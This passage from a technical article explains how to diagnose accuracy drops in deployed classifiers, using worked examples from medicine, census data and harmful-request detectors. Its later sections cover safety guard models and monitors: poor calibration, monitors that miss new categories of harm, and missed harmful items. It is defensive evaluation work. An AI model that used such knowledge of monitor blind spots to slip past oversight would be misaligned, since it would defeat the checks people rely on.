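In two other tests, they trained models on samples with too many people aged 25 or under and applied them to the general population. They also studied classifiers that identify land use in satellite images, trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. The table shows how many percentage points of extra error each term accounts for:

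| Test | Harder familiar cases | Outcome shift | Less familiar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, education left out | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
| Trained only on ages up to 25 | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
| Trained on too many people aged up to 25 | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |
| Satellite images, standard training | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 |
| Satellite images, DANN | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 |

In the Maryland test, outcome shift accounts for about three quarters of the drop. Its standard error is about 1 point, so chance is an unlikely explanation. When Cai and colleagues added education to the West Virginia data and trained a new model, its accuracy in Maryland was 70%, without training on any Maryland data.

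The age tests also gave the expected results. When the training data contained nobody over 25, almost the whole drop came from less familiar cases, and training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data included older people but too few of them, reweighting it raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. The term for harder familiar cases was larger in this second test than in the first, which Cai and colleagues take as a sign that reweighting could work. But the term for less familiar cases was still more than twice as large as the term for harder familiar ones, so an owner who followed the largest term would have collected new data unnecessarily.

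The satellite test compares standard training with DANN, which trains a neural network to represent old and new images so that they are hard to tell apart. DANN is meant to make a classifier more robust, but on the new images it did no better than standard training. For each network, Cai and colleagues matched images on the features in its second-to-last layer. DANN had reduced the difference in features between old and new images, as intended, but images with similar features now had different labels more often in the new data.

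### The choice of features decides the answer

The two satellite networks classified the same images and lost about the same amount of accuracy, 7.4 and 7.0 points. Yet outcome shift explains none of the drop for one network and three quarters of it for the other. The two analyses used the same labels and differed only in the features.

If two populations differ in something that the features leave out, the difference counts as outcome shift, just as the symptom that the model didn't use counted as model failure in the earlier hospital example. Suppose that in both West Virginia and Maryland, 80% of people with a degree have a job and 50% of those without one do. If 20% of an age group have degrees in West Virginia and 40% in Maryland, the employment rate for that age group is 56% in West Virginia and 62% in Maryland. An analyst who matches people only on age will find that P(Y|X) has changed,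 but the change will disappear if the analyst also matches them on education, because the states differ only in their share of graduates.

Both descriptions are correct for the features used, but an owner who settles on "outcome shift" without checking further may pay for new labels when adding a missing input would fix the problem.

Adding every available feature can make the two populations impossible to compare. For example, if the domain classifier's inputs include the date, it can separate old cases from new ones perfectly, which leaves no overlap. A useful feature affects how likely the model is to make a mistake, rather than only revealing where a case came from.

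Cai and colleagues note that an analyst can match the two populations on a subset of the classifier's inputs, on background information about each case, or even on the label itself. Matching on the label measures label shift.

### When the matching variable is noisy

Matching can also fail because researchers measure the right feature inaccurately. The best-known case involves ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that was long the standard test for image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues made a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new images.

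Recht and colleagues tried to make the new images as easy as the old ones. They showed human annotators images from both sources, recorded how often the annotators agreed that an image matched its label, and chose new images with agreement rates similar to those of the old ones. But a rate based on a few annotators is only a rough measure of how clear an image is.

Suppose annotators accept a clear image 90% of the time and an ambiguous one 50% of the time, and that 7 out of 10 annotators accept a particular image. If 80% of the images in the original collection are clear, this image has about a 66% chance of being clear, and its expected true acceptance rate is 76%. If only 40% of the images in the new pool are clear, an image with the same 7 votes has a 25% chance of being clear and an expected rate of 60%. The new image is therefore likely to be harder, even though both received the same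 votes.

Engstrom and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) and estimated that correcting for this bias left only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained. Most of the apparent failure to generalise arose because the new images were harder than their measured agreement rates suggested.

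## Which groups or features account for the drop?

A small change in average performance can hide a large failure in one group. If a detector's error rate rises from 10% to 30% on a tenth of its traffic and stays at 10% on the rest, the overall rate rises only to 12%. Models with similar overall results can also perform differently within groups. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) reports such differences among mortality models with AUCs between about 0.78 and 0.82.

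If an owner tested every group separately, some would look worse by chance. With 20 independent groups and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the probability of at least one false alarm is 64%.

### Searching for a group that has become worse

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, propose a method called SHIFT that avoids this problem by searching for a group on one part of the data and testing it on another. The test for outcome shift works like this:

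1. Split the labelled cases from development and deployment into two parts.
2. On the first part, estimate the error rate for each kind of input in development and in deployment. Put the inputs whose error rate has risen by more than a set tolerance into a suspect group.
3. On the second part, test whether the group's average error rate has really risen by more than the tolerance.

A separate test for covariate shift looks for a group whose members have become harder to classify on average. For example, coding questions may now include more questions about malware, which the detector has always classified less accurately.

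The user chooses the tolerance and the smallest group worth finding. Singh and colleagues suggest that a change of 1 or 2 percentage points might matter in healthcare, and recommend at least 100 cases in the smallest group. A minimum group size of 5% therefore requires about 2,000 cases. Self-harm prompts made up 0.04% of OpenAI's sample, far too few for this method to find a failure confined to them, so an owner would have to sample them separately.

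SHIFT can also miss larger groups. In a simulation with 2,000 cases, it detected an outcome shift only 56% of the time when the shift affected 7.8% of cases, although two older tests did worse.

A toxicity classifier was only 1.3 points less accurate on online comments that mentioned women than on others. But SHIFT found a group of at least 5% of comments in which covariate shift had lowered accuracy by more than 5 points. In that group, comments that mentioned women were more often about politics, race and identity than the others were.

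### Testing which features explain the drop

If SHIFT finds a group, it tests possible explanations. To test whether a change in patients' ages explains the drop, for example, it estimates how much each group's performance would have changed if only the age distribution had changed, with patients of a given age otherwise the same as before. If any group's performance fell further than estimated by more than the tolerance, age alone is not enough to explain the drop.

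SHIFT flags a feature when the test fails to rule it out. With a small sample, the test can rule out very few features, so many may remain flagged. The flagged features are therefore possible causes to investigate.

Singh and colleagues found a data error by following up one such lead. They took a model built at an academic hospital to predict whether heart failure patients will return to hospital, and applied it at a hospital that treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points overall, but by 15.4 points in a group containing 42% of the second hospital's patients. The number of emergency visits was the main feature flagged for both kinds of shift. They then found that the two hospitals' data recorded these visits differently. After they corrected this, the test for covariate shift no longer found a significant drop.

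In their other study, a model of public health insurance coverage was 13.7 points less accurate in Louisiana than in Nebraska, where they had trained it. Accuracy fell by 19.4 points in a group containing about half of the Louisiana sample, and demographic features could explain the drop. The researchers compared retraining the model for everyone with an update that used demographic features and applied only to the affected group:

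| Model | AUC, everyone | AUC, affected group | AUC, group harmed by general retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.692 | 0.590 | – |
| Retrained for everyone | 0.730 | 0.673 | 0.418 |
| Updated for the affected group only | 0.748 | 0.677 | 0.664 |

Both updates helped the affected group about equally. The targeted update appears to have avoided harm elsewhere, but the confidence intervals in the last column are wide and overlap (0.246 to 0.592 and 0.468 to 0.836).

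### The order of the changes

An owner may want to divide the total drop among the changes instead of testing for a large effect. Each change's share can depend on the order in which the owner applies the changes. In the earlier example with easy and hard requests, hard requests rose from 20% to 50% of all requests, and their error rate rose from 30% to 40%.

Changing the mix first, as before, takes the overall error rate from 10% to 17.5% and then to 22.5%. Changing the error rates first takes it from 10% to 12% and then to 22.5%.

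| | Mix first | Error rates first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 7.5 points | 10.5 points | 9 points |
| Outcome shift | 5 points | 2 points | 3.5 points |

The two orders differ by 3 points because the changes interact. Hard requests' share of traffic rose by 30 percentage points and their error rate rose by 10 points, and 30% of 10 is 3. These 3 points count toward whichever change comes second.

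The last column contains the Shapley values, which come from a method in game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. A change's Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders. For n changes, let v(S) be the change in loss when only the changes in set S have happened. The share of change d is then:

share of d = (1/n) Σ [v(S with d) − v(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every set S that excludes d. Here |S| is the number of changes in S, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) explains, for bank forecasts, that the shares still add up to the whole difference but no longer depend on one chosen order. Each added change doubles the number of combinations to evaluate, so ten changes require 1,024.

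Averaging divides the interaction equally, which is only a convention, and it doesn't show how much a repair would achieve. If the owner restored the old error rate on hard requests, the overall error rate would fall from 22.5% to 17.5%, a drop of 5 points rather than the 3.5 that averaging assigns to that change. An owner choosing a repair should calculate the effect of undoing the change it targets while the others remain.

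### The causal graph behind the shares

In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) use Shapley values to divide a performance drop among several changes. They start with a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and treat each variable's distribution given its direct causes as one mechanism that may have changed. To estimate performance when only some mechanisms have changed, they reweight the development cases, much as in the matching methods described earlier.

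Researchers tested one attribution method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained in the Midwest and applied in the South. They removed some older patients from the training data, so they knew that age should account for part of the drop in performance. The Brier score, the average squared difference between predictions and outcomes, rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this increase, or 29.5%, to age. Adding older Midwestern patients and retraining removed 36.6% of the drop. This worked better than retraining with the 250 available Southern cases, either alone or added to the original data.

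The graph can change the answer completely. Suppose a detector catches 60% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If harmful requests rise from 20% to 40% of traffic, its error rate rises from 16% to 22%. The owner can match cases on whether the detector flagged them, and draw the arrow either way:

| Assumed direction | Change in the cause | Change in the effect given the cause |
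|---|---|---|
| Label causes input | 6 points | 0 points |
| Input causes label | 1.4 points | 4.6 points |

The data are identical in both rows. With the first graph, the whole increase comes from prevalence. With the second, most of it looks like outcome shift, because a request with a given result is now more likely to be harmful. Zhang and colleagues note that it's generally impossible to tell from data alone which graph is right. In their study of tumour images from five hospitals, they drew the arrow from image to label because pathologists assigned the labels by looking at the images. The method then attributed most of the accuracy drop to changes in the images. An analyst who treated the tumour as the cause of the image would divide the drop between different mechanisms.

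Averaging over orders doesn't remove this dependence. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) limits the orders to those consistent with a graph of which features come first, and the shares it gave features in a census income model changed when a more detailed graph replaced a coarse one. SHIFT requires less causal knowledge because it can test and reject a proposed explanation.

### Why pooled AUC is different

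SHIFT and the method of Zhang and colleagues use a loss calculated for each case. *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining* (2025) points out that AUC cannot be calculated this way. AUC is based on pairs of one positive and one negative case, and in a pool of several groups, many pairs contain cases from two different groups.

Pooled AUC can therefore fall even if performance is unchanged in every group. Suppose a detector serves a chat product and a coding product, and half the requests to each are harmful. It ranks requests within each product perfectly, but scores every coding request higher than any chat request. Of all pairs of one harmful and one harmless request, it misranks only those with a harmful chat request and a harmless coding request. If 90% of requests come from chat, these are 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of pairs, and the AUC is 0.91. If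 the products have equal traffic, the AUC is 0.75.

Nothing has changed within either product. The fall matters if the owner uses one threshold for both products, because no single threshold can separate harmful from harmless requests in both. With a separate threshold for each product, the detector would still make no mistakes.

*The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) introduced a measure of this problem called xAUC disparity. It is the difference between the probability that a positive from one group outranks a negative from another and the same probability with the groups swapped. In the example, these probabilities are 0 and 1. The paper's audits of models that predict reoffending, income and cardiac arrest found disparities that were not evident from the AUCs within each group.

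Pooling groups can also make a poor classifier look good. If two groups of equal size have 90% and 10% positive cases, a classifier that only tells the groups apart has a pooled AUC of 0.90 but an AUC of 0.50 within each group. For this reason, *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (2026) calculates AUC separately for each group of patients before combining the results.

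A change in the mix of negatives can also lower AUC. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) studies programs that check one requirement of an AI model's answer, such as its format, but are scored on how well they predict whether the whole answer succeeds. If q is the share of failed answers that meet the requirement, even a perfect checker has an AUC of 1 − q/2, because it cannot separate those failures from successes. On school maths problems, a perfect format checker's AUC fell from 0.922 to 0.519 as the model being checked learned the format. In another test, an imperfect checker had a higher AUC than a perfect one (0.532 versus 0.515) because the imperfect checker's scores also carried a little information about the other requirement.

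### When the better detector in every group loses overall

The choice between two detectors can also depend on the mix of groups. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, use this formula for the difference between detectors A and B:

AUC of A − AUC of B = Σ q_g q_h π_g (1 − π_h) d_gh / [p(1 − p)]

The sum covers every pairing of groups g and h, including each group with itself. Here q_g is group g's share of cases, π_g is the share of its cases that are positive, and p is the overall share of positives. The term d_gh is A's advantage over B in ranking positives from g above negatives from h. The difference is an average of these advantages, weighted by how often each pairing occurs. It is quadratic in the mix because the formula multiplies the groups' shares together.

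Let A be the detector that ranks perfectly within chat and within coding, and suppose B ranks 80% of pairs correctly both within and between products. A's accuracy is then 20 percentage points higher than B's within each product. It is also 20 points higher when a harmful coding request is compared with a harmless chat request, but 80 points lower when a harmful chat request is compared with a harmless coding request. With equal traffic, A's accuracy is 5 points lower on average, so B ranks more pairs correctly overall even though A is better within both products. B stays ahead as long as chat makes up between about 28% and 72% of traffic.

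Movahhedrad and colleagues looked for such reversals in published results for 35 uncertainty methods, which score how likely a language model's answer is to be wrong. The data contained 11,019 answers to questions from four tasks, and the 35 methods form 595 pairs. They used about half the answers to choose comparisons and the other 5,414 to check them. On those 5,414 answers, one method did better within every task in 239 pairs. In 66 of these pairs (28%), the other method did better overall for some mix of the tasks.

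Many of the reversals depended on how the researchers marked the answers. For one set of questions, the published labels required an exact match with a stored answer, and a looser rule changed 676 of 2,000 labels. In the first half of the data, there were 62 pairs in which one method won within every task but lost at some mix. Of these, 55 were still reversed at the same mixes in the second half under the published labels, but only 13 were under all three marking rules the researchers tried.

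Differences in scale between tasks caused the 66 reversals. Replacing each score with its approximate rank among scores from the same task eliminated all 66. In a smaller test on another language model, this adjustment only reduced the one reversal from 0.037 to 0.026, although the remaining gap could be due to chance.

Reversals were rarer for four scores that predict an image classifier's mistakes on distorted photographs. When the distortions were grouped into four families, one score beat the other within every family in 15 of 18 comparisons, and all 15 winners stayed ahead at every mix. When the 15 types of distortion were treated separately, one score won within every type in 14 comparisons. The winner was certain to stay ahead at every mix in ten of these and lost by at least 0.05 at some mix in one. The other three were inconclusive.

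### Choosing between two detectors

A benchmark's overall AUC therefore shows which detector is better for that benchmark's mix of cases. An owner who will use one threshold everywhere should redo the comparison for the expected production mix and other plausible mixes. This requires no new labels if the benchmark records each case's group and each group behaves in production as it does on the benchmark. Trying every mix of two groups is a useful start. It revealed every reversal among the 35 uncertainty methods, but Movahhedrad and colleagues prove that it can miss reversals involving three or more groups.

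If the owner can set a separate threshold for each group, the comparisons within groups matter more. Converting scores to ranks within each group puts them on a common scale, but it discards real differences in risk between groups. For example, if coding requests are harmful more often than chat requests, a detector should give them higher scores on average. Even after conversion, which of two uncertainty methods was better depended on the mix in 347 of 595 pairs, down from 422 before, mostly because different methods were better at different tasks.

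## What can be learned when only flagged cases are labelled?

Labels from flagged cases show how often a classifier's flags are right, but not how many positives it misses. Most production labels come from flagged cases. For example, moderators review blocked requests, and doctors order biopsies after abnormal scans. To estimate the misses, somebody has to label some unflagged cases too.

Flagged cases also have a narrow case mix. In the five-group example, suppose the owner labels only the cases with predicted risks of 0.7 and 0.9. Ten cases at each risk include 16 positives and 4 negatives, which form 64 positive-negative pairs. The model ranks 27 of these correctly and ties 30, so its AUC is 0.656, compared with 0.82 on all five groups, even though the model is as valid as before.

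The owner can make a fairer comparison by calculating the model-based AUC on the same flagged cases. For the valid model, it is also 0.656. If the true risks have moved towards 0.5, as in the second version of the example, the observed AUC on flagged cases is 0.563, and the owner can detect the failure from the gap of 0.094 between the observed and model-based AUCs. But a fault that only affects cases below the threshold would change neither figure.

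### Verification bias

Verification bias arises when a test's result influences who gets a definitive diagnosis and researchers analyse only the people who got one. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) gives an example with 1,000 people, of whom 100 have a disease. The test detects 80 of them and wrongly flags 90 healthy people, so its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 90%. Doctors verify all 170 positive results but only 10% of the 830 negative ones, and find 2 of the 20 missed cases. Among the verified people, sensitivity appears to be 80 out of 82, or 98%, and specificity appears to be only 47%.

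Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. It scales up the results in each group to the size of the whole group:

- corrected sensitivity = n₁a / (n₁a + n₀b)
- corrected specificity = n₀(1 − b) / [n₀(1 − b) + n₁(1 − a)]

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of flagged and unflagged cases, a is the share of verified flagged cases that are positive, and b is the same share for verified unflagged cases. In Alonzo's example, n₁a is 80 and n₀b is 830 × 2/83 = 20, which gives the true sensitivity of 80%.

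The correction can be large in real studies. Alonzo applies it to a study of stress echocardiography, an ultrasound test for heart disease. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) applies it to SPECT, a heart scan that uses a radioactive tracer.

| Test | Patients verified | Sensitivity, uncorrected | Sensitivity, corrected | Specificity, uncorrected | Specificity, corrected |
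|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress echocardiography | 78 of 487 | 74.1% | 24.0% | 65.0% | 94.4% |
| SPECT | 471 of 2,688 | 97.5% | 81.9% | 14.4% | 59.2% |

The method assumes that, among patients with the same test result, the decision to verify does not depend on whether they have the disease. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". Under it, precision needs no correction.

The assumption fails if doctors verify the patients who look most ill, for reasons that nobody records. When Arifin and Yusof used a model in which the decision to verify can depend on the disease itself, the estimated sensitivity of SPECT fell further, to 71.2%. Another approach is to calculate the sensitivity under every possible set of diagnoses for the unverified patients. With 409 unverified patients in the echocardiography study, the sensitivity could be anywhere from 10% to 83%.

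If the reasons for verification were recorded, researchers can apply the correction within groups defined by those reasons. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a version for patients whose verification depended on several screening tests. A detector's owner could similarly group requests by the detector's result and by whether a user complained.

### Sampling the unflagged requests

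Suppose a detector receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. It flags 60 of the harmful requests and 99 harmless ones. Reviewers who label all 159 flagged requests can calculate that precision is 38%, but they learn nothing about the 40 harmful requests among the 9,841 that the detector let through.

The owner now labels a random sample of 500 unflagged requests and finds that 2 are harmful. Scaling up gives 9,841 × 2/500, or about 39 missed requests, and an estimated sensitivity of 60%. This estimate is almost exactly right, but the owner can't know that. The 95% interval for the share of harmful requests among the unflagged ones runs from 0.05% to 1.4%, which means 5 to 142 missed requests and a sensitivity between about 30% and 93%. With 2,000 labels and 8 harmful requests found, the interval for sensitivity would still run from about 44% to 78%.

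The sample has to be random. If the 500 requests came from user complaints and 20 were harmful, the same calculation would give 394 missed requests and a sensitivity of 13%.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, show how unstable the correction is when reviewers find few missed cases. In their example of 500 screened patients, doctors biopsy 40 of the 400 with normal scans. The corrected sensitivity is 77% if they find two cancers and 87% if they find one. Cronin and Vickers also describe a study that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% for a cervical cancer test. Finding one missed case would have reduced it to 70%.

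The AUC has the same problem. Cronin and Vickers simulated 5,000 patients with a true AUC of 0.750 and selected about 10% for verification, favouring those with high test results. Five selections from the same patients gave corrected AUCs from 0.550 to 0.852. Over 2,000 simulations, the corrected AUC averaged close to the true value, but the estimates were about as imprecise as those from a fully verified study of 100 patients.

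### Stratified sampling by score

An owner can estimate the number of misses more precisely with the same number of labels by dividing the unflagged requests into score bands and sampling each band separately. Suppose 841 of the 9,841 unflagged requests score just below the threshold and contain 32 of the 40 missed cases, while the other 9,000 contain 8. Labelling 250 requests from each band gives an estimate with a standard error of about 19, compared with about 27 for a simple random sample of 500. A simple random sample would need around 1,000 labels to do as well.

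Each label then needs a weight equal to one divided by its request's probability of review. Requests near the threshold get a weight of 841/250, or about 3.4, and the others get a weight of 36. This is inverse-probability weighting:

estimated sensitivity = total weight of flagged positives / total weight of all positives

Flagged requests have a weight of 1 if reviewers read all of them. The same weights can go into the weighted AUC formula used for matching populations. Weighting cannot help if some kinds of request have no chance of review.

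If reviewers find ten harmful requests near the threshold and none among the low scores, the detector has an estimated 34 misses and an estimated sensitivity of 64%. Finding one harmful request among the low scores would add 36 to the estimated misses and reduce the estimated sensitivity to 46%. Stratification therefore helps less when a detector gives very low scores to many of the harmful requests it misses.

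The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation, so Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) tested stratified sampling in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*. The simple keyword filter they applied to 1.7 million comments was nearly 95% accurate but caught only 33% of the toxic comments. The best stratified designs needed about half as many labels as random sampling to estimate how much toxicity remained.

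Wei and colleagues recommend bands with equal numbers of cases. Reviewers label a small pilot sample in each band, then allocate more of the remaining labels to the bands where the results vary most. A poor scoring model makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias it, because people assign the labels.

The reduction in labelling can be larger. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) simulated a classifier that identifies paragraphs about wages. Sampling 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands reduced the spread of the sensitivity estimates from 0.034 to 0.014. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, sampled most heavily where its model's predictions were least certain, then used inverse-probability weights.

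These calculations assume that reviewers read every flagged case. If they read only a sample, the number of true positives is uncertain too, and the interval for sensitivity has to allow for both uncertainties.

### Estimating performance without labels

Machine-learning researchers have tried to avoid labelling deployment data altogether. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose average thresholded confidence. Confidence here can be the probability that a model gives to its chosen class. The method has three steps:

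1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled development cases held out of training, for example 90%.
2. Find the confidence level that 90% of those cases exceed.
3. Count the share of deployment cases above that level. If it is 82%, the estimated accuracy is 82%.

Across several image and text datasets, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But a classifier's accuracy is of little use when positives are rare. In the sampling example, the detector is 98.6% accurate, while one that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

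Confidence-based estimators can also estimate precision and sensitivity. *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2025) describes one that uses calibrated scores. The arithmetic is the same as for the model-based ROC curve, so the estimates are wrong whenever the probabilities are wrong.

Several newer methods try to correct the probabilities first. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) recalibrates the model for the deployment mix. In slides on this work, Kivimäki (2025) reports that the method gave the best estimates of accuracy, F1 and AUC among those tested on census data. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) calibrates the scores separately for each predicted class.

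In *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) found that averaging a model's confidence often beat more complex methods under simulated covariate shift, although the ranking depended heavily on the case.

Some methods use other information. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) estimates a detector's error rate by comparing its predictions with the class frequencies in its training data. Most estimates were within 0.1 of the true rate, but a change in the real class frequencies could make them inaccurate. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) combines 1,000 unlabelled cases with 20 to 100 labelled ones.

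### Why unlabelled data cannot reveal every failure

No label-free method can detect every outcome shift. In the second version of the five-group example, the true risks move towards 0.5 but the inputs and predictions stay the same. Any method that uses only these must give the same estimate before and after the change. A method that correctly estimates an AUC of 0.82 before the change will still estimate 0.82 afterwards, when the real AUC is 0.678.

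Garg and colleagues prove that nobody can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in deployment without assumptions that determine P(Y|X) there, even with complete knowledge of the development data and the deployment inputs. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), the usual assumption is that P(Y|X) hasn't changed. An owner can't assume this when trying to find out whether P(Y|X) has changed.

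The same unlabelled data can also fit two different kinds of shift. For example, the earlier yes/no test had 80% sensitivity and specificity on development data in which half the cases were positive. Suppose it flags 26% of cases in deployment. If P(Y|X) is unchanged, 80% of the flagged cases are positive. If positives have fallen to 10% of all cases and P(X|Y) is unchanged, only 31% of the flagged cases are positive. Labelling 50 randomly chosen flagged cases would easily distinguish these two possibilities.

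A label-free monitor can still be useful as an alarm. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) trained probes to estimate how likely each verdict of Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier, was to be wrong. In each test run, they added requests and responses from one of ten unfamiliar categories of harm to the classifier's traffic, gradually increasing their share to 30%. A monitor using the probes' estimates raised an alarm in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%. By then, about 400 items from the new category would have arrived in a typical run. On clean traffic, the monitor raised a false alarm in 14 of 90 runs.

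Self-harm prompts were far rarer than that in OpenAI's sample. Sandoval and Topcu also ran five sequences in which they updated the probes after each alarm and then introduced another category. In two of them, the monitor raised no alarm for the last category, so nobody labelled any of it or found out whether the classifier was failing.

The classifier's confidence was a poor predictor of its misses. On one data set, probes that used Llama Guard 3's internal activations caught 70% of the harmful items it had passed, while probes that used only its confidence score caught 22%. Sandoval and Topcu explain that the classifier confidently labelled many of the missed items "safe".

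### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Even complete labels can be misleading if people have acted on the predictions. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond to a warning with fluids and hydrocortisone. Suppose 100 patients each have an 80% risk. If treatment prevents half of the expected 80 emergencies, only 40 occur, and the model appears to have predicted twice the real risk.

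Treatment can also reduce the AUC. Suppose doctors treat everyone in the 0.7 and 0.9 groups of the five-group example, and treatment halves their risk. The observed risks from the lowest group to the highest become 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.35 and 0.45, and the AUC falls from 0.82 to 0.63. The model-based AUC is still 0.82, so the owner would attribute the gap of 0.19 to model failure, even though the model correctly identified the patients who needed treatment.

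*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* notes that worse discrimination after deployment may be a sign of benefit. It also shows that a model can do harm without a drop in performance. For example, if doctors withhold a useful treatment from patients predicted to die, more of those patients will die and the predictions will look accurate.

Blocking users changes the mix of cases a detector receives. Suppose a detector receives 100 harmful requests a day. It catches 57 of the 60 obvious ones and 12 of the 40 subtle ones, so its true-positive rate is 69%. The company then bans many of the people who send obvious requests, and the number of obvious requests falls to 20 a day. The detector now catches 19 of these and the same 12 subtle ones, so its true-positive rate falls to 52% (31 of 60), although it recognises each kind of request as well as before.

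### Holding back the action

An owner can measure these effects by not acting on a small random sample of predictions. The outcomes in that sample show what happens without the intervention, so the owner can compare them with the predicted risks. In the blood-pressure example, if the model were still correct, about 80% of untreated patients with an 80% prediction would have an emergency. But a hospital could hardly justify withholding an effective treatment to check this. It can avoid the problem by running a new model silently before launch, though this won't show whether the model fails later.

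If reviewers label a request by reading its text, they can do so after a detector of harmful requests has blocked it, so nothing harmful has to get through. But if the label depends on what the user does next, the owner has to let some flagged requests pass. In the sampling example, letting 5% of flagged requests pass would let about 3 harmful requests in every 10,000 reach the AI system. Collecting 200 of these harmful requests would take about 670,000 requests in total.

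To study the effect of bans, the owner can keep blocking individual requests but delay the ban for a random 5% of the accounts due to be banned. Giving each delayed account a weight of 20 reconstructs the traffic that would have arrived without bans. If the detector's true-positive rate on this traffic is still 69%, the bans explain the drop. During the delay, these users can keep trying, and some of their requests will get past the detector.

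## How can these methods be applied to a safety or misuse classifier?

Most of these methods come from medicine, where a model predicts a risk from a fixed list of measurements. A classifier for harmful requests takes free text as input, and its score often isn't a probability. Harmful requests are rare, the classifier's owner may rewrite the written policy it applies, and users notice what it blocks. Comparing like cases with like still makes sense, but each of these differences calls for an adjustment. Most of the adjustments are inferences from the medical work, not established practice.

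Singh and colleagues have published one direct application to text, on the toxicity classifier that was less accurate on comments mentioning women. They represented each comment by the 768 numbers the classifier computes for it internally, then ran SHIFT's two tests. The result was significant for covariate shift (p = 0.00) but not for outcome shift (p = 0.83). However, they compared two kinds of comment rather than comparing test data with production data.

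### Scores that are not probabilities

The model-based AUC requires probabilities. Many detectors are guard models, language models trained to write a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) points out that these models don't directly output a probability for each class. An owner can compute a score by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the two words, but there is no guarantee that 70% of requests scored 0.7 are harmful.

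*UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) measured the expected calibration error of six public guard models, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after predictions are grouped into bands by confidence. One small model, Qwen3Guard, had an error of 2 to 9 percentage points on ordinary prompts and replies, but 40 to 49 points on three tests with other formats, such as records of an AI agent's actions. All six models had an error above 30 points on at least one of these three tests.

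The owner should therefore recalibrate the scores on held-out development cases before calculating a benchmark. Temperature scaling divides every log-odds by the same constant, and Platt scaling also adds an intercept. Sandoval and Topcu applied Platt scaling to their probes' estimates of whether a verdict was correct, and calibration error on held-out data from the same source was only 1.1 to 1.4 points.

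Calibration may not carry over to new formats. When Pham and colleagues fitted temperature scaling on their own data, the average error on the three other tests was still 18 points. If deployment brings a new format, comparing detection rates on matched kinds of request is safer because it doesn't use the classifier's probabilities.

Some scores may be missing. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested three reasoning models as monitors with a limit of 16 tokens (word fragments) per answer. None returned a valid score in 100 attempts, because their hidden reasoning used up the limit first. Software that fills in a default score would hide this fault, so an owner should count empty answers before starting an audit.

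### Text without a list of predictors

A clinical model's inputs also describe its case mix, but the owner of a text classifier has to choose which features to describe it with. Useful features include harm category, language, length, number of conversation turns, and how closely a request resembles harmless work.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) paired records of AI agents doing harmful tasks with near-identical records in which the agent refuses at the critical step. Most monitors flagged 28% to 48% of the harmless records. A detector's false-positive rate could therefore rise simply because more of its harmless traffic resembles harmful traffic.

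*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a study of how to train safer language models, uses GPT-4o-mini to assign each training and test prompt to one of eleven harm categories or to "other". It also converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and trains a logistic regression to distinguish training prompts from test prompts, which is a membership model for text. As a reference, the study compares two halves of the training data, and the AUC is 0.50 to 0.51, as expected for samples that don't differ.

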